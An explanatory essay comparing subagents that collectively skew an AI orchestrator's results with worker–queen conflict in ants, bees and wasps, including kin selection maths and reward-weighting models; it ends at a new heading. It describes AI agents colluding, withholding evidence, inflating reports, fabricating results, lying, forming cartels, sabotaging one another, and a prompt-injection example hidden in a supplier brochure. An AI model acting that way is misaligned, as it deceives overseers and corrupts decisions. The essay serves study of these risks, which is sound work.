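# Collective subversion of an AI orchestrator by its subagents, and what insect colonies show about it

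## Orchestrators and subagents, queens and workers

In many AI systems, an orchestrator agent splits a job among subagents and combines what they return. Collective subversion occurs when two or more subagents together steer the combined result away from the orchestrator's objective without disclosing it. Biologists have studied a comparable problem in ants, bees and wasps for decades. Workers usually raise the queen's offspring, but sometimes they kill some of them, lay their own eggs, or kill the queen.

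*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to reach a specified goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that an ordinary program runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model a prompt asking what to do next, carries out the action the model suggests, adds the outcome to the prompt and asks again. After many rounds the prompt is long and cluttered, and it may no longer fit the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. So the program can pass one step to a second loop, called a subagent, which starts with a nearly empty prompt,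 does that step and sends back only the result.

These arrangements vary widely in size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The only structure Anthropic's staff imposed was to tell one lead to split up and assign the work, and to tell the 999 helpers to expect work from it. Some business users are going back to single agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies a single well-equipped agent frequently outperformed a design with subagents, often at lower cost. It still recommends subagents for parallel work, for overloaded contexts and for agents that struggle to choose among their tools. Using one agent also rules out collective subversion, which takes at least two subagents.

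### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to choose a parts supplier. The orchestrator has five subagents read every candidate's bid, delivery record and customer reviews, and score each supplier from 0 to 10. It then averages each supplier's five scores and picks the supplier with the highest average. Using five subagents is sensible because, as Reid and colleagues note, averaging several agents' outputs can correct the errors of any one of them.

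Each delegation begins with a brief, which the orchestrator writes. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming tool Claude Code, explains that even when a user picks a particular subagent by name, the user's message goes to the orchestrator, which turns it into a task prompt. If the company mentioned in passing that it distrusts suppliers with only one factory, and the orchestrator leaves that out, the five scorers have no way to know it.

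The subagent then starts work in a separate context. It has its own standing instructions, the brief, and usually the operator's project-wide rules. It does not have the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has read, although one variant, a fork, inherits the whole conversation. Operators can restrict a subagent's tools. One that scores suppliers, for example, might be allowed to read documents but not to edit them or send email. A subagent can also launch subagents of its own, down to five levels below the main conversation, and only the topmost subagent reports to the orchestrator.

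Whether the five scorers can confer depends on the setup. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes subagents as unable to talk to one another, and Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, treats this as the main difference between subagents and "agent teams", whose members have mailboxes. In more recent versions of Claude Code, according to the manual, a subagent with the messaging tool receives a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to any of them. Martin's 1,000 agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. A hub-and-spoke diagram of an orchestrator and its subagents can therefore omit some of the ways the subagents communicate.

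When the subagent finishes, it returns a summary much shorter than what it read. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-service case in which a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passes on the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. That is at least a twenty-to-one reduction on a small lookup. A scorer that has read a dozen bids might return two lines per supplier.

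So the orchestrator receives a 7 for supplier A and a sentence about late deliveries. It isn't told which pages the subagent skipped, which complaint it discounted or what score it first considered, and it isn't shown the subagent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Claude Code does store each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, by default for 30 days. But an orchestrator that read all five transcripts would fill its context with the material that delegation was meant to keep out, and checking a subagent thoroughly can take about as much work as redoing the job.

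Information is also lost by accident at the same point. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck, because what one subagent finds reaches another only if the orchestrator recognises that it matters and passes it along. It adds that critical details often get lost after several handoffs. The orchestrator can't tell whether a subagent lost a detail or withheld it.

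### What a queen does and does not do

An ant, bee or wasp colony is usually a family. One queen, or in some species several, lays most of the eggs. The workers are females that forage, feed the larvae and defend the nest. Few of them reproduce, but workers in nearly all species keep some ability to lay eggs (Strassmann and Queller, 2007, *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*). Because workers have not mated, their eggs are unfertilised, and in these insects unfertilised eggs develop into males.

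An insect queen doesn't give her workers orders, and honey bees show how a colony manages without them. A forager back from a rich patch of flowers performs more runs of the waggle dance, which signals the location of food, and so recruits more followers than a forager from a poor patch. How vigorously she dances also depends on how fast she can unload. When the colony is short of nectar, the bees that process it crowd towards the entrance and take her load at once, which prompts more dancing. When nectar arrives faster than they can handle it, she has to wait, and she switches to the tremble dance, which draws other workers into processing. Each bee responds to what she can sense for herself, so the workers can make these adjustments without instructions from the queen, who is laying eggs inside the nest and knows nothing about the flowers or the wait to unload.

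In stingless bees, a crowd of workers surrounds the queen at each new brood cell. They fill the cell with food one after another, she lays an egg on top, and they seal it. Strassmann and Queller suspect that this seemingly orderly process is sometimes closer to a contest over who gets to lay in the cell, since far more workers turn up than the job requires and in some species workers do manage to lay there.

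A queen is the colony's reproductive centre, but her workers can override her interests. Their interests only partly overlap with hers, partly because a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. In some colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta*, workers kill many of the queen's male larvae. In certain species whose colonies last a single season, workers may kill the queen near the season's end, when they no longer need her to produce more workers.

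Unlike a queen, an orchestrator assigns tasks, and it has no offspring or genes to pass on. Comparing colonies with AI systems is therefore useful for understanding conflict within a group whose members all contribute to one product, and much less useful for understanding command. The comparison can help explain when subordinates who mostly serve a central member will act together against it, and what stops them.

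### What counts as collective subversion

Suppose five subagents honestly score two suppliers. Supplier A gets 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8, an average of 7.6, and supplier B gets 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7, an average of 7.2, so A wins. A single subagent trying to make B win by changing only its score for A would have to lower an 8 to a 5, which would stand out among sevens and eights. But if the three subagents that gave A an 8 each lower their score by one point, A gets five sevens, averages 7.0 and loses. The altered scores also agree with one another more closely than the honest ones did.

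That is collective subversion in the full sense, in which two or more subordinates together turn a shared result away from the coordinator's objective without disclosing it. If the three subagents had written that they marked A down over its labour record, which nobody had asked about, they would have been disagreeing openly, and the orchestrator could have accepted the point or told them to leave it out. The term fits a colony more loosely, because a queen has interests but no stated objective, and workers have no duty to report.

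Honest error is the hardest thing to tell apart from deliberate steering. Reid and colleagues describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail in the same way on the same input, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes. All five scorers might misread the same badly formatted delivery table, mark A down, and produce exactly the scores that steering would have produced. Correcting the table and running the job again should help distinguish the two. Scorers that had simply misread it should put A back in front, while scorers tilted towards B should still mark A down, perhaps for a different reason. Writing in July 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, and comparatively little from strategic deception. Models have become far more capable since, so that balance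 may have shifted, but a shared mistake is still the first explanation to rule out.

Sabotage by a single agent is a separate and better documented problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents cases of individual frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling material in experimental scenarios. Averaging over five scorers offers some protection against one such agent, but much less against three that skew their scores in the same direction.

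Outsiders can also hijack subagents. Supplier B might hide an instruction in its brochure for any AI reader to give it a 10, and all five scorers would read it. Their scores would then move together, but to serve B's aims, and the remedy would be to control what the subagents read. Claude Code has a partial defence against such text reaching the orchestrator. It scans each subagent's report before the orchestrator reads it, neutralises text that imitates the system's own messages, and flags certain suspicious patterns. Anthropic states that the scan does not assess whether the content is malicious, and it would find nothing to flag in a report that read "Supplier A: 7".

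Sometimes an orchestrator corrupts the result on its own, for example by making up the fifth supplier score. Before a fix in 2026, Claude Code's main agent sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished.

A group can also do harm while serving its orchestrator faithfully. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but were less aligned. Shen and colleagues write that agents which each had alignment training may still complete unethical or illegal tasks as a collective. If the company's orchestrator wanted the cheapest supplier even if that meant breaking the law, and its subagents complied, the company would have a serious problem, but the subagents would not have subverted the orchestrator.

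None of this requires a conscious plot. Ants kill male larvae without first agreeing to do so. Strassmann and Queller use the word "purpose" for colonies as a metaphor, like "selection" in "natural selection", which involves no selector. Subagents can likewise coordinate tacitly, acting together without exchanging messages because they reason alike or see the same signals. Three copies of one model, given the same brief, might each lower A's score by a point because of the same unreported preference. That would count as collective subversion, but lowering the score because they all misread a table the same way would not.

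The definition also avoids inferring a model's intent from its transcript, a mistake Newport warns about. A model's chain of thought does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, and models may sound like scheming machines because their training data contains so many stories about them. A sinister sentence in a transcript is therefore weak evidence by itself, and an innocent transcript does not settle the matter either. An investigator can check how the scores change when the evidence changes, and what the reports leave out, without deciding whether a model "meant" it.

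### The kinds of evidence available

The evidence on insects is older and stronger than the evidence on AI. Biologists have removed queens from colonies, counted the workers that then began to lay eggs, and measured relatedness among nestmates in hundreds of species. Their theory of kin selection explains when helping relatives is genetically advantageous. It predicted that colony members would conflict over the sex of the brood and that workers would destroy other workers' eggs. Strassmann and Queller say these findings would have been completely unexpected without the theory. No theory of AI agents yet has a comparable record of successful predictions.

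For AI, most of the evidence comes from staged experiments, in which researchers give a team of agents a task and watch what it does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. It also notes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they treat one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Five supplier scorers are much closer to tools than to peers, so collusion among peers may not carry over to them. These experiments can show that agents are able to collude under conditions the researchers chose, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

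Real incidents are few, and they fit the definition imperfectly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents need not share its members' safety properties. It cites the hacking campaign known as GTG-1002, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had divided harmful tasks among several agents. Those agents were doing what the people directing them wanted, so the case is about how well dividing up work can hide its purpose. The OpenAI agents that left one another messages in July 2026 come closer to the definition. But Newport acknowledged, in a correction to his own account, that they were many hundreds of independent loops, each of which delegated little or perhaps nothing to secondary loops of its own.

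## When insect workers' interests part from the queen's

Kin selection explains both an insect worker's loyalty to her queen and her occasional disloyalty. A gene can spread by helping its carrier reproduce, and also by helping relatives that are likely to carry copies of it. When biologists write that a worker "favours" an outcome or "values" a relative, they mean that natural selection spreads genes that make workers act that way.

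### Hamilton's rule and haplodiploidy

The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the calculation in 1964. In the version that Strassmann and Queller use, selection favours helping some relatives at the expense of others when

r_b × b > r_c × c

b is the reproductive gain to the relatives who benefit, c is the loss to the relatives who are harmed, and each r is the helper's relatedness to the corresponding group. *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects* (Trivers and Hare, 1976) defines relatedness as the probability that one individual has a given gene if a particular relative is known to have it.

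Suppose a young wasp could rear four offspring on her own. She is related to them by 1/2, so leaving home is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2. For staying to be worth more, her help has to add more than four of her mother's other young if they are related to her by 1/2 on average. If they are related to her by only 1/4, it has to add more than eight, and if they are unrelated, no number is enough. One way a helper can add enough young is by surviving to finish raising the brood if the mother dies while foraging, since a lone mother's dependent young would all die too.

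Colony members seem to have been closely related when insect societies first evolved. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues compared 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. They found that queens originally mated with a single male in all eight social lineages they examined. Mating with more than two males evolved later, and only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to take on the full reproductive role.

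Workers in these insects are more closely related to their full sisters than to their brothers because of how sex is determined, a system called haplodiploidy. Females have one set of chromosomes from each parent, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have a single set from their mother. A gene picked at random from a worker has a 1/2 chance of having come from her father. If it did, a full sister certainly has it too, because all his sperm carry his one complete set, but a brother can't have inherited it because he has no father. If the gene came from her mother, a sister or brother has a 1/2 chance of having it. A worker's relatedness to a full sister is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and her relatedness to a brother is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Her relatedness to her own son or daughter is 1/2.

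Hamilton noticed that a female ant, bee or wasp is more closely related to a full sister than to her own daughter, and suggested that this might explain why so many of these insects live in colonies. But a worker is related by 3/4 to her sisters and only 1/4 to her brothers, so if she raises both in equal measure, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own young. Trivers and Hare concluded that haplodiploidy encourages helping only if workers exploit the difference in relatedness between sisters and brothers, either by raising more sisters than the queen would prefer or by gaining some control over who produces the males, both of which benefit the workers at her expense.

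Workers' interests part from the queen's only if some outcome is worth more to them than to her, and power over the colony doesn't create that difference by itself. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) models colonies in which only the queen reproduces and the two sexes are interchangeable. Selection then shapes the colony as if it were one organism maximising its own reproduction. This holds whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does, as long as the workers are related to her. Workers could therefore run such a colony entirely without any loss to the queen. In real colonies, some outcomes are worth more to the workers than to the queen because colonies raise two sexes and workers can lay eggs.

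### Dividing investment between new queens and males

A colony reproduces by raising new queens and males, which mate and start the next generation of colonies. Sex allocation is how the colony divides its resources between them. Biologists measure it by the resources used to raise each sex rather than the number of individuals, because a young queen can weigh many times as much as a male.

Trivers and Hare combined Hamilton's rule with an older argument by the geneticist R. A. Fisher. When a population invests little in males, the few it produces have many females to mate with, so each unit of investment in males brings more descendants. If the population invests three times as much in new queens as in males, a unit invested in males yields three times the reproductive success of a unit invested in queens. For a worker whose mother mated once, the return is then 1/4 × 3 on a brother and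 3/4 × 1 on a sister. These are equal, so she gains nothing by shifting investment either way, and workers therefore favour a 3:1 ratio of investment in females to males. The queen is related to sons and daughters alike by 1/2, so her returns balance only when the population invests equally in both, and she favours 1:1.

This disagreement sets all the workers, even sterile ones, against the queen, because it doesn't depend on workers laying eggs. It shrinks if queens mate with more males, because sisters with different fathers are less closely related. Workers' relatedness to their brothers stays the same, since males have no father. If every queen in the population lays all the male eggs and has n mates that father equal shares of her daughters, the ratio workers favour is 1 + 2/n to 1. That gives 3:1 with one mate, 2:1 with two and only 1.2:1 with ten. The disagreement also shrinks when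 workers lay the male eggs. Trivers and Hare calculated that in colonies where workers produce all the males, the queen and the workers that don't lay would both favour 1:1.

To test the idea, they gathered data on 21 species of ant with one queen per nest, mostly from nests that biologists had dug up whole while the winged young were still inside. They used dry weight to estimate how much each species had invested in each sex. Every species had invested more in females, by a factor of 1.57 to 8.88, with a geometric mean of 3.45. The trend across species differed clearly from 1:1 but not significantly from 3:1. One of the lowest ratios, 1.59 compared with a predicted 1.94, came from the leafcutter ant *Acromyrmex octospinosus*, the only one of the 21 species in which workers were thought to produce an appreciable share of the males.

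Dry weight probably overstates how much a colony invests in a queen. For one species, *Tetramorium caespitum*, Trivers and Hare could use measurements of energy instead, and the ratio fell from 2.98 to 2.25, still well above the queen's optimum. Alexander and Sherman (1977) raised a harder problem in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, where they argued that multiple mating, egg-laying by unmated females and competition for mates among relatives all complicate the comparison of workers' and queens' interests. If brothers mostly compete for the same females, extra sons add little to a queen's descendants, and she, like the workers, should favour daughters. A surplus of females would then not prove that the workers, rather than the queen, controlled the ratio.

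A later test avoids much of this difficulty by comparing colonies within one species. If some queens in the species mate once and others several times, workers whose mother mated once should concentrate on raising queens, and workers in the other colonies on raising males. Competition among brothers would not obviously produce this split. Researchers confirmed the prediction in *Formica exsecta*, the ant whose workers kill male larvae, and Strassmann and Queller report that it has held in many other species.

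### Who mothers the males

Workers can also lay male eggs. A worker is related to her son by 1/2 and to the queen's son, her brother, by 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Two workers are related by 1/4 through their mother, and by a further 1/2 if they have the same father, which happens with probability 1/n when the queen has n mates who father equal shares of the workers. Relatedness between workers therefore averages 1/4 + 1/(2n), and relatedness to another worker's son averages 1/8 + 1/(4n).

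| Queen's equal mates (n) | Another worker | Own son | Brother | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker values her own sons most in every row, so she always has an incentive to lay. Her interest in other workers' eggs changes with n. When the queen has mated once, every worker gains if a worker's son replaces a queen's son, because she is related by 0.375 to a sister's son and by 0.25 to a brother. The queen loses, because she is related by 1/2 to a son and by 1/4 to a grandson. With ten mates, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son falls to 0.15, so she loses when one replaces a brother. Her best course is then to lay her own eggs and destroy those of other workers. If all the workers destroy one another's eggs, the queen mothers nearly all the males, even though each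 worker is acting in her own genetic interest.

Biologists call this behaviour worker policing, a term that also covers attacks on workers that lay. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Christopher Starr, who suggested in 1984 that workers should interfere with one another's reproduction when the queen has more than two mates. In 1988 Francis Ratnieks strengthened the argument with a genetic model that tested whether a rare gene that made workers police would spread through a population. If policing had no effect on the colony's output, the gene spread when queens mated three times but not when they mated once. Two matings is the break-even point, as the table shows.

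How closely workers are related depends on the queen's effective number of mates, which accounts for males fathering unequal shares of her daughters and equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, found a Saxon wasp queen that had mated with two males but had an effective number of only 1.54, because one male had fathered most of her daughters. Her workers were related by 0.58 on average, so they should still have favoured one another's sons over hers.

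A queen who has mated only once is therefore the most vulnerable to joint action by her workers. They all gain by raising more sisters than she would choose and by replacing her sons with their own. Additional mates bring the workers' preferred sex ratio closer to hers. If she has more than two mates, the workers also have reason to oppose one another's sons.

### The cost of laying workers

A rival explanation for why workers mother so few males is that their reproduction lowers the colony's output. A worker who lays eggs tends to stop foraging and feeding larvae, and to fight with others trying to lay. If enough workers do this, the colony raises fewer young, and even a worker who would otherwise benefit from replacing brothers with nephews can end up with fewer copies of her genes in the next generation.

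*Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) compiles measurements of how much productivity colonies lose when workers compete to reproduce. In queenless colonies of the ant *Leptothorax allardycei*, contests over dominance cut the time workers spent on brood care by 15%. In three species of wasp, queenless colonies with laying workers produced 50%, 75% and 74% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. The wasp figures may overstate the effect of workers' reproduction, because a colony without a queen also loses the eggs she would have laid.

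Ratnieks had already included this possibility in 1988. In his model, policing could spread even under a once-mated queen if it made the colony more productive, and could fail under a queen with three mates if it made the colony less so. How large the gain must be depends on details that few biologists have measured. Olejarz and colleagues worked through a case in which the queen has mated once and policing by half of the workers makes 99% of the males her sons. If output rises in proportion to the share of workers that police, policing spreads when having every worker police would raise output by about a quarter of one percent. This figure assumes that half the workers can do nearly all the policing. If policing by half of them made only 75% of the males the queen's sons, the same formula would require a gain of about 7%. A drop in output of a few tenths of a percent can likewise block policing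 under a queen with three mates. The threshold of two mates is therefore exact only when policing has no effect on output, which Olejarz and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Relatedness also affects how tempting it is to lay in the first place, and here it pulls the other way. Wenseleers and colleagues modelled a colony with no queen and no policing. Each worker who lays gets a larger share of the males but lowers the total that the colony can raise, and she bears part of that loss through her relatives. At the point where the gain and the loss balance, the proportion of workers laying is

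z = (1 − r) / (1 − r + kr)

where r is average relatedness among the workers and k describes how steeply output falls as more of them lay. If output falls in direct proportion, k is 1 and the expression reduces to 1 − r. A quarter of the workers should then lay if they are full sisters, and 70% if their mother had ten mates.

Real queenless colonies are more restrained than that, but the differences between species are as the model predicts. Strassmann and Queller describe a 2006 study by Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks of wasp and bee colonies that had lost their queens. At most 40% of the workers laid eggs, and fewer laid in species with higher relatedness. Relatedness accounted for 62% of the variation in the share of workers that kept helping.

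Lower relatedness therefore makes each worker more inclined to lay eggs and more inclined to stop others from laying. When the queen is present, the second effect can outweigh the first. Honey bee workers are only distantly related by the standards of social insects, yet only 0.01% to 0.1% of them have active ovaries when the colony has a queen. Wenseleers and colleagues found that policing can keep the share this low because it makes laying futile. Relatedness alone can't do so unless the workers are clones.

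### Comparisons across species

If relatedness determines whether workers or the queen produce the males, workers' sons should be common in species whose queens mate once and rare in species whose queens mate many times. There is no reason to expect that pattern if it depends instead on how much worker reproduction harms the colony. Hammond and Keller (2004) tested this in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, using data on 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). They included only colonies with a queen and only studies that used genetic markers to determine the males' parentage.

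For each species, they calculated how much more closely a worker is related to other workers' sons than to its own brothers. In colonies with one queen, this difference is (2r − 1)/4, where r is the relatedness between workers. It is +0.125 if the queen has mated with one male, zero if she has mated with two, and −0.1 if she has mated with ten. They also adjusted for common ancestry, because four honey bee species that inherited a habit from the same ancestor are closer to one observation than to four.

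Workers mothered fewer than a tenth of the males in 72% of the species. In 43 species workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they still mothered fewer than a tenth. Across the whole sample, relatedness had no significant effect on the share of males that workers mothered. The slope was −2.14 (p = 0.13), but would have been 5.48 if relatedness had fully determined the outcome. Colony size made no significant difference either. Hammond and Keller concluded that species differed mainly because of the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony, though they allowed that relatedness might also play a part.

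Hammond and Keller's result is strong evidence that relatedness isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it plays no part. The study had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. Relatedness predicted that workers would favour one another's sons in all but seven of the 50 species. When Hammond and Keller grouped species by the outcome relatedness predicted, the test had two degrees of freedom, so it rested on only three independent comparisons.

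Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a sample of more than 100 species and reached the opposite conclusion about relatedness. According to Bonckaert and colleagues, the 2006 study found that policing was more common, and adult sons of workers rarer, in species whose workers were less closely related. The larger sample makes this the better evidence that relatedness has some effect, but there are still 30 species in which workers seem to pass up a genetic advantage. Bonckaert and colleagues, who included Wenseleers himself, also acknowledged that species that differ in how often queens mate differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the pattern.

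A comparison within one species avoids that problem, and the Saxon wasp was for some years a celebrated example. In 2000 Kevin Foster and Ratnieks reported, from a study of nine colonies, that its workers destroyed one another's eggs only in colonies whose queen had several mates. Bonckaert and colleagues later collected 23 colonies in Denmark, 11 of which had a queen, and found no correlation between relatedness and the share of males that workers had mothered. In one colony whose queen had mated once, workers had mothered all the males sampled from the small cells of the nest and none of those from the large cells. In two other colonies with once-mated queens, workers had mothered none of the males sampled. Where the males grew up and how far the season had advanced did help to explain the pattern. Workers that lay early in the season would slow the growth of the workforce, so the timing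 fits the cost explanation. The chemical coating by which wasps recognise one another also seemed to contain too little information for workers to tell how often their mother had mated. Bonckaert and colleagues left open the possibility that populations of the wasp differ.

Olejarz and colleagues reported in 2016 that direct studies had found policing in every species examined whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. This appears to support Ratnieks's threshold. But they object that supporters of the relatedness theory count policing as a success for the theory when queens mate with several males, and explain it by its benefits to the colony when queens mate once, so neither finding can count against the theory. Hammond and Keller add that the theory influenced which species biologists chose to study. A genetic survey that finds only queen's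 sons also can't show whether workers destroyed other workers' eggs or never laid any.

More than two effective mates is therefore a fairly reliable sign that workers will block one another's sons. A single mate is a much less reliable sign that they will take over male production, though it better predicts how many sisters they will raise. Hammond and Keller point out that workers of the ants *Leptothorax acervorum*, *Formica exsecta* and *Myrmica tahoensis* adjust the sex ratio to their relatedness, as the theory predicts, so they must be able to detect it. Yet in the same colonies, who mothers the males doesn't follow relatedness at all. The likeliest reason is that workers who override the queen may lose more from the colony's reduced output than they gain from being more closely related to the males.

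## Where a subagent's aims can part from its orchestrator's

If the five supplier scorers all run on one model, they are in effect clones, and kin selection theory predicts no conflict among them. Their relatedness is 1, compared with 3/4 for full sisters in a colony whose queen mated once. Under the formula for queenless colonies, no workers lay eggs when relatedness is 1. If the orchestrator is another copy of the same model, kinship gives the subagents no reason to work against it either. Yet AI agents sometimes work against one another, so something other than kinship must divide them.

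### Weights, likeness and reward

A model's closest equivalent to genes is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Genes and weights both carry tendencies from one individual to the next. But genes vary within a colony, and a worker who rears more sisters leaves more copies of her own variants. Subagents don't reproduce, and every instance of a model that an operator starts runs on the same weights, however well earlier instances did their jobs. The weights change only when a developer trains the model further, so a subagent that skews a supplier score passes nothing on unless the developer later trains the model on that transcript and rewards the skewed score.

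Relatedness has no good counterpart among subagents. In a colony, it determines how much a worker gains from another's offspring. Identical weights make two subagents likely to respond alike to similar prompts, but don't give either a stake in the other's success. How alike they respond also varies from task to task, whereas two sisters' relatedness is fixed for life. Copies of one model may act differently because their instructions differ, and separate models that learned from much the same text may make the same choice.

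The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts can be highly correlated across instances. If many agents work in the same codebase and something in it triggers misbehaviour in one, it is likely to do the same in the others. Subagents that are clones have no genetic motive for conflict, but they can more easily depart from the orchestrator's objective together.

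Training reward is a closer match for fitness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the effect of this on any trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection, including kin selection:

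ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

T is the average level of a trait across everything the model might output, s is how much of the trait a particular output shows, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive when the outputs that become more likely tend to show more of the trait. The last term measures any change in how much of the trait the same output shows. It is zero for traits that a reader can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

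The population in this equation consists of outputs, each paired with its prompt. Reward makes a kind of answer more common but doesn't benefit the instance that gave it. A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to appear in rewarded outputs, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

They demonstrated it with a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They trained three models at each of five levels, with the suggestion right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. In a later test, one of the three models at 50% followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The effect stayed near zero at 10% and 25%, where the suggestion was no more reliable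 than a random guess among the four options.

The equation's estimate of the change ended within 0.016 of the measured value, but the equation accounts for changes between saved versions of a model and doesn't forecast them. A subagent whose briefs usually hint at the right supplier could learn in the same way to echo the brief instead of reading the bids, even if nobody meant to reward echoing.

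### Individual and team reward

A developer who trains subagents as a team has to decide whose success to reward. Suppose each of five subagents receives w times a score for its own report plus (1 − w) times an equal share of the team's result. If one subagent inflates its report, for example by claiming to have checked every delivery record when it checked half, its own score rises by 0.3. The team's result falls by 0.5, so each member's share falls by 0.1.

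If one subagent inflates and the others don't, it comes out ahead when

0.3 × w > 0.1 × (1 − w)

which means w must exceed 0.25. If all five inflate, each still gains 0.3 on its own report but now bears its share of five losses. Inflation then pays only when 0.3 × w > 0.5 × (1 − w), so w must exceed 0.625.

| Weight on individual reward (w) | Change in reward for a lone inflater | Change for each if all five inflate |
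|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

When w is 0.5, each subagent does better by inflating, whatever the others do, but all five are worse off if they all inflate. Training can produce this outcome. The copies share parameters, so a training step that makes one more likely to inflate does the same to the rest. If the algorithm credits each report only with the reward of the copy that wrote it, inflation spreads whenever w is above 0.25, even if every copy ends up with less reward than it started with. If the algorithm credits each report with the total reward of all five, inflation spreads only when w is above 0.625.

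The condition for a lone inflater has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w and 1 − w in place of the two relatednesses. A larger weight on the team's result makes harm to the group matter more, as higher relatedness does in a colony. The similarity of the copies also matters. If each of the other four has an even chance of making the same change, a subagent should expect to bear three losses of 0.1, and the threshold rises to 0.5. Among clonal insects, however, a loss to any of the five would have its full weight in selection, because all of them carry the same genes. In training, such a loss affects a subagent's reward only as far as the developer's formula includes it, and the developer can change that formula between training runs.

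Real training is messier than this. Graders make mistakes, and some would catch the inflation. The team's loss also isn't always proportional to the number of subagents that distort their scores. In the supplier example, the winner didn't change when one subagent lowered its score by a point, but the decision reversed when three did. When a single subagent's distortion doesn't hurt the team, any weight on individual reward favours it.

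The choice of algorithm can have a similar effect. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, which judges each output by how far its reward is from the average of a comparison group. If a developer compared five teammates with each other, the team reward they share would cancel out, and any weight on individual reward would again favour inflation. Comparing several teams that attempted the same task would avoid this.

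Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what weight, if any, their training puts on individual reports. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the only publicly known kind of multi-agent training teaches agents to work as subagents for an orchestrator. It expects that rewarding agents by their apparent contribution would encourage them to free-ride, claim credit falsely, and obscure their work so that others can't claim it. This prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, and no experiment supports it yet.

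### Differing briefs and learned habits

Different instructions can also bring subagents into conflict, even when nothing in their training rewards it. In an Anthropic experiment that the Cooperative AI Foundation describes, several agents worked on a shared codebase, and each had orders to convert it to a different programming language. Although they were all Claude agents, they tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. However, the researchers had built the conflict into the instructions, whereas an orchestrator would normally give five supplier scorers almost the same brief.

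A milder divergence can arise by accident. If the orchestrator's brief leaves out the company's distrust of suppliers with only one factory, the subagents scoring suppliers will pursue a different objective from the company's. They aren't subverting anything, because they don't know about the difference. But a subagent comes much closer to subversion if it finds evidence that its brief is wrong, keeps following the brief, and leaves the evidence out of its report.

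Habits from earlier training can affect a subagent's behaviour even when the briefs agree. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. According to the Foundation, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for its model Opus 4.8. This is better evidence than a transcript, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. Training for cooperation can also leave habits. OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents in general.

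### Learning to please the grader

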